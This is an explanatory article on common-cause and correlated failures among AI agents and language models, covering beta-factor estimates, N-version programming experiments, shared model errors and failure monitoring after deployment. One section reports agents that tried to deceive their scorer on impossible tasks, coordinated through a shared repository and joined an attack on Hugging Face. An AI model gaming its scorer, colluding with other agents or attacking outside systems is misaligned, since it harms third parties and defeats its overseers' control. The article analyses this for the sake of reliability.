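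Engineers call several failures with a shared cause a common-cause failure. The NRC has found that a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a nuclear plant often comes from a greater potential for such failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into a root cause, such as a wrong specification, and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it, such as shared software, procedures or location. For two agents, the coupling factor might be the same underlying model or the same ambiguous instructions.

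The most common way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The beta factor *β* is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each component fails with probability *p*, two components fail together with a probability of approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If two agents each fail 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures, the probability that both fail is 0.1% + (0.9%)² = 0.108%, almost 11 times the probability for independent agents. Over 90% of these joint failures have a common cause.

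In this model, a common cause disables every component, so adding components hardly helps. A third agent would reduce the rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Reducing *β* from 10% to 1% would lower the rate for two agents to about 0.02%.

Engineers often estimate *β* with a checklist. The one in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions about topics such as physical separation and staff training. It gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the parts that act, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary and that fixing one or two weaknesses doesn't change the result. There is also little reason to expect these ranges to fit language models.

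Testing the two agents separately doesn't establish how often they fail together. To show with 95% confidence that they fail together on less than 0.01% of tasks, an evaluator needs to run both on about 30,000 tasks without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that at the reliability levels aircraft need, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

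### Separately written programs

Some engineers had hoped to get independence through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the programs vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a large test of this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

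Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one small application. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

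Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs, across languages and agent systems, used the wrong circle in a geometric check.

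Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote:

| Failures in a million tests | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting reduced the mean by two thirds but hardly changed the 95th percentile. It worked well against the worst program, which had 10,469 failures, most of them not shared with other programs. Those failures accounted for more than half of the single-program mean. Voting couldn't help when two of the three programs had the same fault. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 tests. If all 18 shared one fault, 31% of the groups would contain at least two of them, which is close to the 32% of groups that failed at all. Most groups never failed and about a third failed about 400 times each, so an average over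 all groups doesn't describe either kind.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 smaller problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

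### Errors that language models share

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors, but many remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

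This matters to anyone who compares two models' answers to detect mistakes. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 3% of questions. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the comparison will miss the errors on 1.8% of all questions, instead of 1% with random matching. Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

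A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best of them. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers often won the vote because models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

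Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group is wrong, because voting can't select the right answer in those cases. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Some of the 17 problems may have faulty answer keys, which would also make every model appear wrong.

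Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are independent. All three might be wrong together either a quarter of the time or never.

For two agents, their failure rates and the correlation between their failures are enough to calculate how often both fail on the same task. Chen found that the errors of 15 leading and cheaper models had an average correlation of 0.38 on one set of questions and 0.46 on another. If agents with a 1% failure rate had the same correlations, two of them would fail together on 0.4% to 0.5% of tasks, roughly 40 to 50 times as often as independent agents. The models in Chen's test failed much more often than 1% of the time, so the correlation for rarer failures could be quite different.

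A company can try to choose a checking agent whose mistakes differ from those of the first agent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. They then checked whether pairs that wrote differently also made different mistakes on ten other tests. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the most different fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth. But the relationship was weak once they allowed for accuracy and similarity in meaning, so running both agents on the company's own tasks is a better guide.

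### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. The company meant to isolate them, but they installed software from the same internal repository and could see traces of each other's activity there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them used the repository to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

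The 700 were 58% of the agents that used the message board, but only a small percentage of all the agents launched. An agent that used the board was therefore far more likely to join the attack than one that didn't. The board may not explain the whole difference, because many agents found it while already looking for ways to cheat.

Part of the cause was common to many agents. OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to deceive the scorer instead. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But the agents also influenced one another directly. One agent coordinated much of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments traceable to it.

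In a cascading failure, one failure leads to the next. Rausand and Lundteigen treat cascading failures separately from common-cause failures, and the beta-factor model doesn't cover them. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't have revealed this behavior either, because the agents needed each other to carry it out. To estimate how often agents fail in a large group, an evaluator has to test them in a group, with the tools and infrastructure they will share.

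METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

### What to monitor after deployment

A company that uses an agent should record the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures. Thirty failures from one server fault call for a different response than 30 unrelated ones. Similarly, the NRC's handbook for assessing events at nuclear plants allows analysts to count several failures of a component within a short time as one if a bad repair caused them all.

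The handbook also covers faults that haven't yet stopped a component from working. For an agent, the equivalent might be a wrong payment that a reviewer blocked. If a component fails a test but works on later attempts, and nobody can find the cause, analysts still assume it was faulty for some time and look for similar cases in past reports. Likewise, a company should keep an agent's failure on record even if a rerun succeeds.

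As in testing, the company should also check a random sample of apparent successes.

The monthly counts show whether failures are related. For independent tasks with a low failure rate, the variance of the counts is about the same as their mean. Suppose an agent doing 1,000 tasks a month has these failures over a year:

6, 3, 12, 8, 31, 5, 2, 9, 14, 7, 18, 5

The mean is 10, as expected for a 99% agent, but the variance is 65. If the tasks were independent and the failure rate constant, the variance would exceed 18 in only about one year out of twenty. Dividing 65 by the expected variance of 9.9 gives a design effect of 6.6, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 between tasks in the same month. A steady rise in the failure rate would also increase the variance, so the company should check whether the counts follow a trend.

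The correlation affects how to interpret a bad month. If failures are independent, an agent with a 99% success rate has 20 or more failures in only 0.3% of months, so a month with 20 would be strong evidence that the agent had become worse. With a correlation of 0.01 and a smoothly varying rate, about 15% of months have 20 or more failures. The company should still look for the cause, but it has much less reason to think the long-run failure rate has changed.

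### When a test figure stops applying

A change in the mix of tasks can make the overall figure wrong even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 monthly tasks are routine, with a failure rate of 0.5%, and 100 are complex, with a rate of 5.5%. The company should expect 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 failures. If the number of complex tasks rises to 300 and the total stays the same, it should expect 3.5 + 16.5 = 20. The rates for the two kinds of task still hold, so the company can recalculate the average without new tests, but it needs new tests for any kind of task that the original tests didn't include.

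A new model version invalidates the separate rates too. It can also change the outcome of every task at once, so the update is itself a possible common cause. The company can limit the damage by first giving the new version a small random sample of tasks.

Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%. If the company switches all its tasks to the new version, it should expect 100 failures in the first month. If it first tries the version on 50 tasks and withdraws it after three failures, it has an 89% chance of catching the problem, assuming independent outcomes. A version that still fails 1% of the time would have a 1.4% chance of being withdrawn by mistake.

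A 50-task trial of a new version can detect a large decline in reliability, but it is too small to re-establish a claim of 99% reliability. Even if the new version fails none of the tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%.
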